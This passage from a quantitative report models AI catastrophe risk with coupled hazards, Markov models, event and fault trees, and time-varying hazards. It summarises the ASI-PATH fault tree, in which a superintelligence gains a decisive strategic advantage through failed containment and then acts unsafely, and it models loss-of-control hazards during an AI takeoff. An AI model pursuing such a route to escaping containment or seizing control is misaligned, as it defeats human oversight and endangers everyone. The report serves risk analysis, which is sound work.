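The approximation is good for a few years but much too high at twenty, because it ignores that a world can suffer only one catastrophe and that each trigger event leaves fewer worlds in the baseline state, where trigger events can happen. Including the next term of the series multiplies the coupling term by 1 - (a + h1 + 2h0)T/3. At ten years that factor is 0.8, which reduces the coupling term from 2.5 points to 2.0.

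Over one year, coupling adds only 0.025 percentage points to a risk of 0.5%. Someone who re-estimates the risk every year and asks only about the coming year could reasonably ignore coupling. Over 20 years, however, it accounts for about two-fifths of the total risk, and adding up one-year estimates based on today's conditions would miss nearly all of that contribution.

Longer chains of failures take even longer to add much risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely, and that war would increase existential risk. If such an attack occurs at rate c and raises the rate of war by d, the added probability of catastrophe over a short period T is approximately c × d × (h1 - h0) × T³/6. It grows with the cube of the period because three events have to happen in order.

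### Beating the plain sum

Any trigger event that raises the hazard of catastrophe makes the total risk higher than it would be if the failures were independent. The total exceeds the sum of the separate risks only if this coupling adds more than pq, the overlap that the sum counts twice.

Let route A have a catastrophe hazard hA. Let route B have a catastrophe hazard hB and also a survivable trigger event, at rate a, that multiplies hA by k. As the only route, A contributes about hA T - hA² T²/2, and B contributes about hB T - hB² T²/2. B's trigger event adds nothing to B's own figure, because it acts only on a route that is absent. With both routes present, h0 is hA + hB and the added hazard is (k - 1)hA, so the total is about

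(hA + hB)T - [(hA + hB)² - a(k - 1)hA] T²/2

Subtracting the two separate contributions leaves

hA [a(k - 1) - 2hB] T²/2

The total is therefore superadditive, to this order of approximation, when

a(k - 1) > 2hB

The condition does not depend on the hazard of route A, which affects the size of the excess or shortfall but not which of the two occurs. The total risk is greater than the sum when route B does more damage through its survivable events than through its catastrophes. In the running example, k is 0.029/0.004 = 7.25, so the left side of the condition is 0.125 and the right side is 0.002. The condition therefore holds, and the total risk is 16.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the sum of the separate risks.

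If route B has no catastrophes of its own, the total risk is greater than the sum of the separate risks whenever the multiplier is above 1. The EA Forum entry *compound existential risk* describes a similar case. Climate change may pose only a small existential risk by itself, but it could increase international tension and so set off an AI race. A list of separate risks would put climate change near the bottom and leave out most of its contribution to the total.

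The condition is much harder to meet when route B is itself very dangerous. Take the rates from the earlier table, 0.02 a year for misuse and 0.03 for loss of control, and add survivable misuse events at another 0.02 a year. If these double the hazard of losing control, a(k - 1) is 0.02 and 2hB is 0.04. The total over 20 years rises from 63.2 to 66.4 percent, still almost 12 points below the plain sum. If they multiply it by five, a(k - 1) is 0.08 and the condition holds, but only for a while:

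| Period | Independent total | Coupled total (k = 5) | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22.1% | 24.0% | 23.4% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 44.1% | 44.0% |
| 20 years | 63.2% | 71.1% | 78.1% |

After about ten years, the plain sum overtakes the coupled total. By year 20, the plain sum is larger whatever the multiplier, because even if every survivable misuse event immediately led to loss of control, the total would be 1 - exp(-1.4), or 75.3 percent. The plain sum eventually passes 100 percent, so over a long enough period it exceeds any possible total. A claim that the total AI risk is greater than the sum of the separate risks is therefore incomplete unless it states the time period.

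Trigger events can act in both directions. If alignment incidents also occur at a rate b and multiply the hazard of route B by m, the total is superadditive when a(k - 1)/hB + b(m - 1)/hA exceeds 2. A trigger event can also raise the hazard of its own route, as when one misuse event inspires imitators. This raises the total, but to this order it raises the stand-alone risk of misuse by the same amount, so it does not help the total exceed the sum of the separate risks.

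### When the first failure is already final

A model from engineering shows exactly why coupling can raise the total risk only through events that the world survives.

In 1961, the statistician John Freund described a two-component system in which the failure of one component changes the failure rate of the other. The R Documentation page *freund61*, which covers software for fitting the model, gives two-engine planes and paired organs such as kidneys as examples. Kvam and Peña (2003), in *Estimating Load-Sharing Properties in a Dynamic Reliability System*, trace the wider family of models to work in 1945 on bundles of yarn, where each broken fibre increases the strain on the rest. They also mention nuclear plants, where several valves may keep cooling water moving around a reactor. The failure of one or two can raise the water pressure on the others, so the spare valves give less protection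 than they would if the valves failed independently.

Hong (2010), in *Failure rate of a bivariate exponential distribution*, works out the symmetric case. Both components start with a failure rate λ, and after the first failure the survivor's rate becomes θλ. The time to the first failure has a constant hazard rate of 2λ whatever θ is, because θ takes effect only once a component has failed. The probability that both have failed by time t does depend on θ:

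P(both by t) = 1 - [2 exp(-θλt) - θ exp(-2λt)]/(2 - θ)

(The formula needs a separate version when θ is exactly 2.) Let both rates start at 0.02 a year and let the survivor's rise to 0.06, so that θ = 3. Over 20 years:

| | No coupling (θ = 1) | Coupling (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A given component fails | 33.0% | 40.3% |
| Both fail | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| At least one fails | 55.1% | 55.1% |

Coupling makes each component more likely to fail, but the extra failures occur only in systems where the other component has already failed, so the chance of at least one failure does not change.

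If the two components are misuse and loss of control, each ending in catastrophe, the bottom row is the total risk. Even if a misuse catastrophe made loss of control three times as likely, this total would not change, because a catastrophe would already have happened. Suppose instead that the components are two safeguards, such as a company's monitoring of its AI systems and a government's ability to shut those systems down, and that catastrophe requires both to fail. Then the middle row is the total risk, and coupling more than doubles it. This second case is the three-state model from the previous section with a = 0.04, h1 = 0.06 and h0 = 0, which means there is no direct path from baseline to catastrophe.

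Milder coupling still matters for safeguards. If two components share a constant load equally and the failure rate is proportional to the load, the survivor's rate doubles after the first failure. The chance that both fail within 20 years is then 19.1 percent, compared with 10.9 percent without coupling. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards in a safety case means assuming that the load on one does not rise when the other fails.

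### When the baseline risk is already high

Coupling also can add little to the total risk when catastrophe is likely without it. If we multiply both hazard rates in the running example by twenty, to h0 = 0.1 and h1 = 0.6, and keep the trigger rate at 0.02, a trigger event adds twenty times as much hazard as before. But coupling raises the total risk over 20 years only from 86.5 to 90.6 percent, a gain of 4.1 points, compared with 6.7 points in the original example.

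The most that any harmful trigger event could add, even one that brought catastrophe immediately, is

exp(-h0 T) × [1 - exp(-aT)]

which is the probability that the world would otherwise have survived, times the probability that the trigger event happens. For the running example this ceiling is 29.8 points. For the high-risk version it is 4.5 points, and the coupling has already used up nearly all of it. People who think catastrophe almost certain and people who think it unlikely may therefore agree on how war affects AI safety and still disagree about how much the effect matters to the total.

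Sienicki and Sienicki find the same problem in a different kind of model. Their risk score combines several factors and adds extra terms for pairs that reinforce each other. An S-shaped curve then converts the total to a score between zero and one. They point out that a positive pair term does not guarantee a positive interaction in the final score. Depending on the starting input, the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two factors adds 2 to the input of the curve and their combination adds a further 0.5. From a starting input of -5, each factor alone raises the score by about 0.04, and both together raise it by 0.37, far more than the sum. From a starting input of 1, each alone raises it by 0.22, but both together raise it by only 0.26, far less than the sum.

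### Trigger events that make the world safer

Tosch and Holmes (1977), in *A Generalization of Freund's Bivariate Failure Model*, remark that one component's failure may put more strain on the other, or possibly less. Likewise, a trigger event that leads governments to supervise AI closely may have a hazard multiplier below 1, in which case the coupling term a(h1 - h0)T²/2 is negative. With h1 = 0.001 in the running example, a fifth of the baseline rate, the probability of catastrophe over 20 years is 8.2 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without coupling.

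In such a model, preventing the trigger event would make catastrophe more likely. But the model estimates only the probability of catastrophe and leaves out the harm the trigger event itself does. A war that lowers the risk of a later catastrophe by about one percentage point could still result in a much higher expected loss than no war.

Protective coupling also changes the total risk less than harmful coupling of the same proportion. A trigger event that divides the hazard rate by five lowers the total by 1.3 points, while one that multiplies it by five raises the total by 5.6 points, to 15.1 percent. A protective event can at most remove the existing hazard. Even if the first trigger event made catastrophe impossible, the total would fall only to 7.9 percent, because the baseline hazard would still apply until that event.

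This asymmetry matters when the direction of the effect is unknown. Suppose a modeler thinks a war is equally likely to multiply the hazard by five or divide it by five. The average of the two totals is 11.6 percent, about 2 points more than with no coupling, so leaving coupling out because its direction is uncertain would understate the risk in this example. For the average to fall back to 9.5 percent, the modeler would have to think the war about four times as likely to lower the hazard as to raise it.

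### Two trigger events together

The hazard rates after a war alone and after a misuse event alone do not determine the rate after both. Suppose that a war multiplies the baseline rate of 0.005 by six, as before, and that a misuse event multiplies it by three. There are two obvious ways to combine these multipliers.

| State | Hazards that add | Hazards that multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.005 | 0.005 |
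| After a war | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| After a misuse event | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| After both | 0.040 | 0.090 |

If the hazards add, the two events raise the baseline rate of 0.005 by 0.025 and 0.010, to 0.040. If they multiply, the baseline rises by factors of 6 and 3, to 0.090. Multiplying always gives the higher total when both events raise the hazard. With multipliers k and m, the joint increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases by (k - 1)(m - 1) times the baseline rate, which here is 10 × 0.005 = 0.050. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis and Bamia, 2020) proves the corresponding result for any number of risk factors in medicine.

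Once both events have happened, it matters a lot whether their hazards add or multiply. The chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is 33.0 percent if they add and 59.3 percent if they multiply. The difference is much smaller when the risk is calculated from the start, before either event has happened. If each event occurs at a rate of 0.02 a year, the total risk over 20 years is 19.0 percent with added hazards and 20.8 percent with multiplied ones, because most worlds do not have both events, and in those that do, the second often comes late.

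Whether hazards add or multiply also affects where prevention does the most good. Blocking the effects of a misuse event in peacetime lowers the hazard rate by 0.010. After a war, it lowers the rate by 0.010 if hazards add, but by 0.060 if they multiply. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, recommend looking at these absolute differences even when a statistical model uses ratios, because the differences show how many cases an intervention would prevent.

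The main example is lung cancer. In one set of data, the risk was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. The separate increases add up to 1.4 percentage points, but the joint increase is 4.39, so the effect is strongly superadditive. It is still less than multiplicative, because smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which would give a joint multiplier of about 53, and the actual one is 41. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, because asbestos adds 3.55 points to a smoker's risk and only 0.56 to a nonsmoker's, even though it multiplies the smoker's risk by less.

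*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) combined 17 studies and found a similar but weaker pattern. In the ten studies that compared people with and without lung cancer, the joint effect of asbestos and smoking was 1.44 times what addition predicts and 0.91 times what multiplication predicts, with an uncertainty range that includes exact multiplication. In the seven that followed groups of people over time, the joint effect was only 1.11 times the additive prediction and about half the multiplicative one. Even for two well-known causes of a common disease, with tens of thousands of people to study, the estimated joint effect falls between the two predictions and depends on the kind of study.

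Nobody has comparable data on AI, so a modeler would have to argue from how the trigger events cause harm. Adding the risks is natural if the events open separate paths to catastrophe. Multiplying them is natural if catastrophe requires two steps in a row and each event makes a different step easier. For instance, war might weaken the testing that would catch a dangerous system, and a misuse event might damage the networks needed to shut it down. Ngamwong and colleagues also mention serial processes as a possible source of multiplication. However, a modeler could not infer the mechanism from whether the risks add or multiply. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

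Adding the effects of protective events can produce a negative risk, which is impossible. Katsoulis and Bamia imagine two drugs that each cut a risk by 75 percent. Adding the two reductions would leave a risk of minus 50 percent of the original, so they advise researchers to treat *not* taking each drug as the risk factor. Likewise, if two trigger events each lower the hazard rate from 0.005 to 0.001, adding their effects gives a rate of -0.003, while multiplying gives 0.0002.

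Three trigger events can combine differently from what their pairs suggest. Katsoulis and Bamia studied deaths among 15,903 Greek women and three risk factors: smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. For each pair of factors without the third, the estimated joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For all three together, it was larger. The total interaction was not statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance, but such a pattern is mathematically possible. In the eight-state model, the hazard rate after a misuse event, a war and an alignment incident have all occurred is a separate assumption, and it could be high even if every pair of events looked harmless together.

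## How do these models differ from event trees?

Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety mostly use event trees and fault trees, and researchers have drawn similar diagrams for AI catastrophe.

An *event tree* runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe. Lee, Gwak and colleagues (2024) describe the method as dividing an accident into success and failure scenarios, according to whether specific conditions are met, such as whether a device works. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose that terrorists have a 10 percent chance of releasing an AI-designed pathogen, and that health authorities would then have a 20 percent chance of failing to contain it. The path to an uncontained outbreak has a probability of 2 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

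A *fault tree* starts from the bad outcome, called the "top event", and works backwards through logic gates to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate requires every failure below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two independent failures have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives pq and an OR gate gives 1 - (1 - p)(1 - q). Engineers often combine the two diagrams, using a fault tree to calculate the probability at each branching point of an event tree.

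### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The path begins with a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It then undergoes a "takeoff", producing increasingly capable successors, one of which may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

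The top event requires a superintelligence to gain this advantage and then to act unsafely. Each half has three conditions of its own:

| A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage if all of these hold | It acts unsafely if all of these hold |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| Someone builds a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
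| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

AND gates join all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. If each condition had an independent probability of 80 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 1.6 percent. Barrett and Baum give no such numbers. They treat every node in their tree as true or false because they judged that rigorous estimates would take significant further research. They intended the tree as a foundation for that research and, in the meantime, as an aid to communication and to choosing precautions.

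Such a tree grows quickly in its lower layers. People might try to make the AI's goals safe through mathematical proof, training during takeoff, or something else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 30 nodes at the bottom. A race between developers would probably make many of the 30 more likely at once, and a modeler who treated them as independent would miss this.

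Barrett and Baum represent some common influences by adding arrows from possible interventions. Safety research, for example, has a separate arrow to each of the 30 nodes because it may help more at some nodes than at others. This part of the diagram is an *influence diagram*, which shows how one event or decision changes the probability of another.

Researchers also disagree about which gates are right. Safety measures built into the seed AI might be enough, or developers might also need to intervene during takeoff. Barrett and Baum therefore label two of their gates "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four measures that developers could build in beforehand. If any one measure would keep the AI safe, this part of the tree fails only when all four fail. If all four are necessary, it fails when any one of them does. If each measure independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, this part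 has a 6 percent chance of failing in the first case and a 94 percent chance in the second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible combination of gates its own probability.

A written description can leave even an apparently settled gate ambiguous. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate the condition with "and". They must mean "and", because a superintelligence that remains contained has not gained a decisive advantage.

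The tree does not include dates, although Barrett and Baum think the date of the seed AI matters. An earlier seed AI might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to make it safe. So an earlier date could make one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely. A modeler could give these two conditions different probabilities for early and late dates, but could not simply multiply six overall probabilities.

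### Catastrophe with and without a disaster first

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose analysis of AI failure modes dates from October 2026, make a simpler division. They separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale disaster from those that do not. (They call the disaster a "catastrophe", but the world may survive it, so it is closer to what this report calls a trigger event.) An outcome is existential if it is human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The total probability is then

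P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × P(existential outcome, given a disaster) + P(existential outcome without a disaster)

The last term covers cases such as a gradual but irreversible transfer of decisions from people to AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that dropping it means assuming that its probability is zero. They put no numbers into the formula, which follows from the rules of probability alone and so does not assume independence.

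With illustrative numbers from the running example, the product is 31.5 percent times 26.7 percent, or 8.4 percentage points, and the last term is 7.9 percentage points.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a disaster and an existential outcome can occur together without one contributing to the other. In the running example, catastrophes that follow a trigger event account for 8.4 points of the total risk, but removing trigger events would lower the total by only 6.7 points. The reduction is smaller because some of those worlds would have suffered a catastrophe anyway, at the baseline hazard rate.

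They also point out that a good policy can make one branch look worse. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 20 percent, with 15 points for recoverable disasters and 5 for existential ones. A policy that cuts the recoverable share to 7 points and the existential share to 4 lowers the total to 11 percent. The chance that a disaster proves existential rises from 25 to 36 percent, even though existential risk itself falls from 5 to 4 percent.

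### The running example as a tree

A modeler could turn the running example into an event tree with two questions. Does a trigger event happen within 20 years? Does catastrophe happen within 20 years?

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of a trigger event is 1 - exp(-0.4), or 33.0 percent. (The 31.5 percent above is slightly lower because it leaves out worlds where catastrophe comes first.) On the branch without a trigger event, the baseline hazard gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. On the other branch, the obvious choice is the elevated hazard of 0.03 a year, which gives 1 - exp(-0.6), or 45.1 percent. The total is

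0.330 × 45.1% + 0.670 × 9.5% = 21.3%

This is 5 points above the correct answer of 16.3 percent, because the modeler has applied the elevated hazard to all 20 years. Trigger events that happen within the period come after about nine years on average, and until then the world faces only the baseline hazard. If the trigger event happens in year s of a period of T years, the chance of catastrophe within the period is

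1 - exp(-h0 s - h1(T - s))

Averaging this over the possible dates, with early dates slightly more likely than late ones, gives 30.0 percent.

| How the modeler treats the trigger event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect on the hazard | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| It raises the hazard for all 20 years | 45.1% | 9.5% | 21.3% |
| It raises the hazard from its own date onwards | 30.0% | 9.5% | 16.3% |

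An event tree with the correct conditional probabilities reproduces the total exactly, however strongly one event affects another, so event trees do not assume independence. The hard part is finding those probabilities. Here the 30.0 percent came from the hazard rates, so the modeler needed most of the multi-state model to fill in the tree.

Rougher methods can come close to the multi-state result. Putting every trigger event at year 10 gives 29.5 percent for the branch and 16.1 percent for the total. Splitting the trigger branch into one branch per decade, with each event at mid-decade, gives a total of 16.2 percent. For a single total over a fixed period, the multi-state model has little advantage over a careful event tree.

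### What a tree fixes in advance

An event tree has a fixed sequence of questions and covers a fixed period, so it can hide the order and timing of events, recovery, repetition and the effect of a longer horizon. Multi-state and conditional hazard models are more useful for questions about these.

The order of failures matters when each makes the other more likely. Suppose that wars and alignment incidents each have a hazard rate of 0.02 a year, that each event triples the rate of the other, and that there are no catastrophes. An event tree that branches on war first would correctly show a 40.3 percent chance of war within 20 years, and a chance of an alignment incident of 63.2 percent if there is a war and 24.8 percent if there is none. Preventing all wars would reduce the chance of an incident to 33.0 percent, not the 24.8 percent a reader might infer from the tree, because the incident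 rate would stay at 0.02 a year. The 24.8 percent figure is lower because alignment incidents often lead to war in this example, so the worlds that happen to avoid war are disproportionately those that never had an incident.

A yes-or-no question also leaves out when a war happens, and an early war is much more dangerous than a late one. In the running example, the chance of catastrophe by year 20 is 42.3 percent with a war in year 2 and 13.9 percent with a war in year 18. The two-question tree would show no benefit from diplomacy that delayed the war from year 2 to year 18, because the war would still happen within 20 years.

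Event trees have a similar problem with recovery. After an alignment incident, a laboratory may repair its monitoring and a government may restore the inspections it had suspended. With the recovery rate of 0.2 a year used earlier, the correct value for the trigger branch falls from 30.0 to 18.4 percent. A modeler could add a third question to the tree about whether the world recovers, but a recovery after six months and one after fifteen years would then share a branch.

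If the model lets the world recover, trigger events can also repeat. A country might suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack, rebuild its defences and suffer another one years later. In the running example with recovery, a second trigger event happens within 20 years in only 3.5 percent of cases, so one question about trigger events is nearly enough. Within a century, the figure rises to 38 percent, and the modeler would have to add questions about a second event, a third and so on, and decide where to stop.

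Finally, the probabilities in a tree hold for one horizon. A safety institute that built a tree for the next 20 years could not extend it to 50 by changing the chance of a trigger event alone:

| Horizon | Trigger event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.1% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 20 years | 33.0% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 16.3% |
| 50 years | 63.2% | 59.9% | 22.1% | 46.0% |

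This table again assumes no recovery. If the institute updated every number for 50 years except the 30.0 percent on the trigger branch, its total would be 27.1 percent instead of 46.0 percent. In a multi-state model with constant rates, the modeler changes only T.

A large enough tree could handle all these problems by branching every year on the state of the world. With two survivable states and the possibility of recovery, it would have 2²⁰, or about a million, survivable paths after 20 years. Most of these would be redundant, because under the Markov property all paths in the same state in the same year have the same probabilities of future events. Merging the paths that share a state each year would leave only three probabilities to update, one for each state. This is the discrete-time version of the three-state model.

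### What engineers found when they compared the methods

Nuclear engineers have the most experience with this choice. In a *dynamic event tree*, they connect the branches to a computer simulation of the plant. Whenever a pump might fail or an operator might act, the simulation splits into copies that continue separately. Karanki and Dang note in *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees* (2016) that analysts no longer have to specify the sequence of chance events before simulating the plant's response.

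Karanki and Dang compared a dynamic event tree with a conventional one for a medium-sized pipe break at Zion, a decommissioned nuclear plant in the United States. *Dynamic methods in PSA*, a summary from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, explains why timing matters in such an accident. A larger break loses water faster, but the pressure also drops sooner, so low-pressure pumps can inject water earlier. A smaller break loses water more slowly, but those pumps can't help until the pressure has come down.

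Analysts using conventional trees keep the number of scenarios manageable by choosing a few limiting cases and making cautious assumptions about them. When a single break size represented the whole range, choosing 6 inches instead of 7 changed the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by about a factor of ten. In the later comparison, which grouped breaks by size, the estimated frequency was 3 in a million per year with the conventional model and 0.6 in a million with the dynamic tree.

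The two methods also gave different results for different break sizes. In the conventional model, the largest breaks were the most likely to lead to core damage, followed by the smallest. In the dynamic tree, the probability of core damage was similar for all sizes, and the small breaks contributed more to the total only because they were more frequent.

The overestimate resembles the 21.3 percent in the running example, where the modeler assumed the worst date for the trigger event. A cautious overestimate may be good enough for showing that a reactor meets a safety limit. It is less suitable for choosing between AI policies, because it may exaggerate one route to catastrophe more than another. Simplifying a tree can also lower the estimate. In the running example, leaving out the effect of the trigger event lowered the total to 9.5 percent. Karanki and Dang describe their findings as specific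 to the case they studied.

Other engineers have used Markov models for the digital systems that control reactors. Mandelli, Aldemir and colleagues argue in *Markov/CCMT modeling of the benchmark system* that conventional trees may not adequately represent the dependence between failures in some of these systems. *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies*, a 2009 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists features that cause problems for trees, including feedback loops, long delays between a fault and its consequences, and components whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier. A world in which war weakens AI safety and AI incidents make war more likely has at least the feedback loops and the dependence on earlier events.

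The report models a controller that keeps the water in a steam generator close to a set level. The controller fails if the water rises more than 30 inches above that level or falls more than 24 inches below it. The engineers followed the system through a day in which the reactor's power rose from 70 to 78 percent, stayed there and came down again. If a valve stuck while the power was rising, the water level usually ended up too low. But if the water had started 1 percent below its normal level, the same fault could leave it too high. An event tree with a single branch for "valve stuck" would not show this difference.

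Engineers have also extended fault trees into *dynamic fault trees*, in which some gates depend on the order of events. For example, a gate could represent a catastrophe that occurs only if a laboratory's monitoring fails before an alignment incident, since working monitoring would have caught the incident. Analysts often convert these trees to Markov models to calculate probabilities.

The NRC report does not show that dynamic methods give better risk estimates for this system. Reviewers of an earlier stage of the project had asked how the results compared with those of a conventional analysis, and this was still unanswered in 2009. The dynamic models revealed new sequences of failures that could follow a switch from analogue to digital control. In the demonstration, these sequences added only modestly to the plant's overall risk, and the engineers called that figure preliminary.

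Researchers in the earlier stage had also found that better methods still need data. Aldemir, Stovsky and colleagues (2007) considered the acceptability of the failure data the hardest problem in *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*. Reactor engineers can at least inject faults into a controller to see how it responds, but modelers of AI catastrophe cannot run such tests on governments and laboratories.

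### When a tree is enough

*Survey of Dynamic PSA Methodologies* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2015) notes that conventional event trees are easy to learn and build, and that they help engineers communicate. A reader can follow a single path, change a number they dispute and see how the total changes. The matrix exponential in a multi-state model is harder to check by eye.

A tree may also need fewer inputs. Suppose it branches on whether a misuse event, a war and an alignment incident happen, and then on whether catastrophe does. It needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 probabilities, while the eight-state model described earlier needs 20 transition rates, or 32 with recovery. The questions for experts are also more natural to ask. An expert on international relations may be able to estimate the chance of catastrophe within 20 years if there is a war, but may never have thought about a transition rate. Experts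 do need to be told when the war starts, or each may imagine a different date.

This problem mostly disappears when a trigger event can happen only once, comes early and has lasting effects. If a war breaks out halfway through the first year of the running example, the correct chance of catastrophe by year 20 is 44.4 percent, almost the same as the 45.1 percent from the simple tree. A government that is already at war and wants to know the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years could use the simple tree with little loss of accuracy.

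A tree may also suit a route with a fairly direct path to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws step-by-step paths for six kinds of risk without trying to quantify them. Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks, and classes the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as one. For risks with feedback loops and cascading effects, Chin recommends methods that analyse the whole system.

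Modelers can combine the two approaches. According to the NRC report, engineers use dynamic methods for the few nuclear plant systems that need them and feed the results into the existing trees, and they never intended these methods to replace trees for a whole plant. For AI risk, a modeler could keep a readable tree as the main diagram and use a three-state model to calculate the 30.0 percent on its trigger branch. They would have to recalculate that number if the horizon or the recovery rate changed.

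## What changes when the hazards themselves vary over time?

Most of the models so far give each state of the world a constant hazard rate, which fits AI badly. AI systems are becoming more capable, which probably makes losing control of them more dangerous, while safety researchers are learning how to prevent it. The hazard rate will rise or fall depending on whether capabilities or safety research advances faster, even without a war or other trigger event.

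Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that any constant positive hazard of extinction makes extinction certain eventually. At the running example's baseline rate of 0.005 a year, catastrophe would come after 200 years on average. If the rate instead halved every 20 years, the cumulative hazard would never exceed 0.144, and the world would have an 87 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

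The pattern also matters over a shorter period. Suppose the baseline hazard in the running example doubles every five years, from about 0.0009 a year to 0.0148, so that it still adds up to 0.1 over 20 years. Without trigger events, the probability of catastrophe is still 9.5 percent. With trigger events at the same rate of 0.02 a year and the same hazard multiplier of six, it rises to 18.5 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when the baseline hazard is constant, because trigger events now tend to come before most of the baseline hazard.

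| Date of the trigger event | Catastrophe by year 20, constant baseline | Catastrophe by year 20, rising baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 42.3% | 44.5% |
| Year 10 | 29.5% | 39.3% |
| Year 18 | 13.9% | 20.5% |

The forward equations still hold when the transition rate matrix Q(t) changes over time, but exp(Qt) generally no longer solves them. A modeler then has to solve them numerically in small time steps.

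### State hazard and step hazard

How fast the danger builds up depends on whether it comes from having powerful AI systems or from building them. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The total danger from these steps depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take.

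The distinction between state and step risks goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese classes asteroid strikes and nuclear war as state risks, because their cumulative probability grows for as long as the world is exposed to them. He treats the first superintelligence as a step risk, because the danger is concentrated around a single event. Gan applies both ideas to AI itself, with each new model bringing a step hazard when developers build it and a state hazard for as long as it exists.

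Let F be the level of capability, h(F) the state hazard and k(F) the step hazard. If safety researchers learn nothing along the way, the cumulative hazard of going from F = 0 to F = 1 is

H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability at F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Only the first integral depends on speed. As an invented example, if the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard totals 0.1 over the whole climb, a ten-month climb has a cumulative hazard of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. A twenty-month climb has 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 26 percent. Slowing down raises the risk in this example because it lengthens exposure to dangerous systems without improving anyone's ability to control them.

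In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises their result as showing that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when standing still is not safe. The case for slowing AI down therefore depends on what people do with the extra time.

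### A model with a rising hazard

Gan's model covers a "takeoff" period that starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard rate of an irreversible loss of control is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × F'(t)] × exp(-S)

F'(t) is the pace of progress, so the bracket adds state hazard to step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves them.

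The model starts from the AI Futures Project's figures given earlier, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed. Gan then assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability index. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up research, so the second half of the index takes only about three months. Gan's formulas give this path:

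| Month | Capability | Hazard rate per month | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 14.6% |
| 15.1 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 29.3% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.365 | 51.6% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% |

Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's other estimate, that capping each company's risk would lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan models the cap as a twelve-month pause at the start. To produce 40 percent, a month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which Gan calls the fitted productivity.

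Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month across three companies and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. If safety research has less than 0.57 of its fitted productivity, no rule can guarantee both. At 0.69 or more, a policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay" can. Under this policy, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then follows the original development path a year late, using only an eighth of its now larger computing power, and puts the rest into safety.

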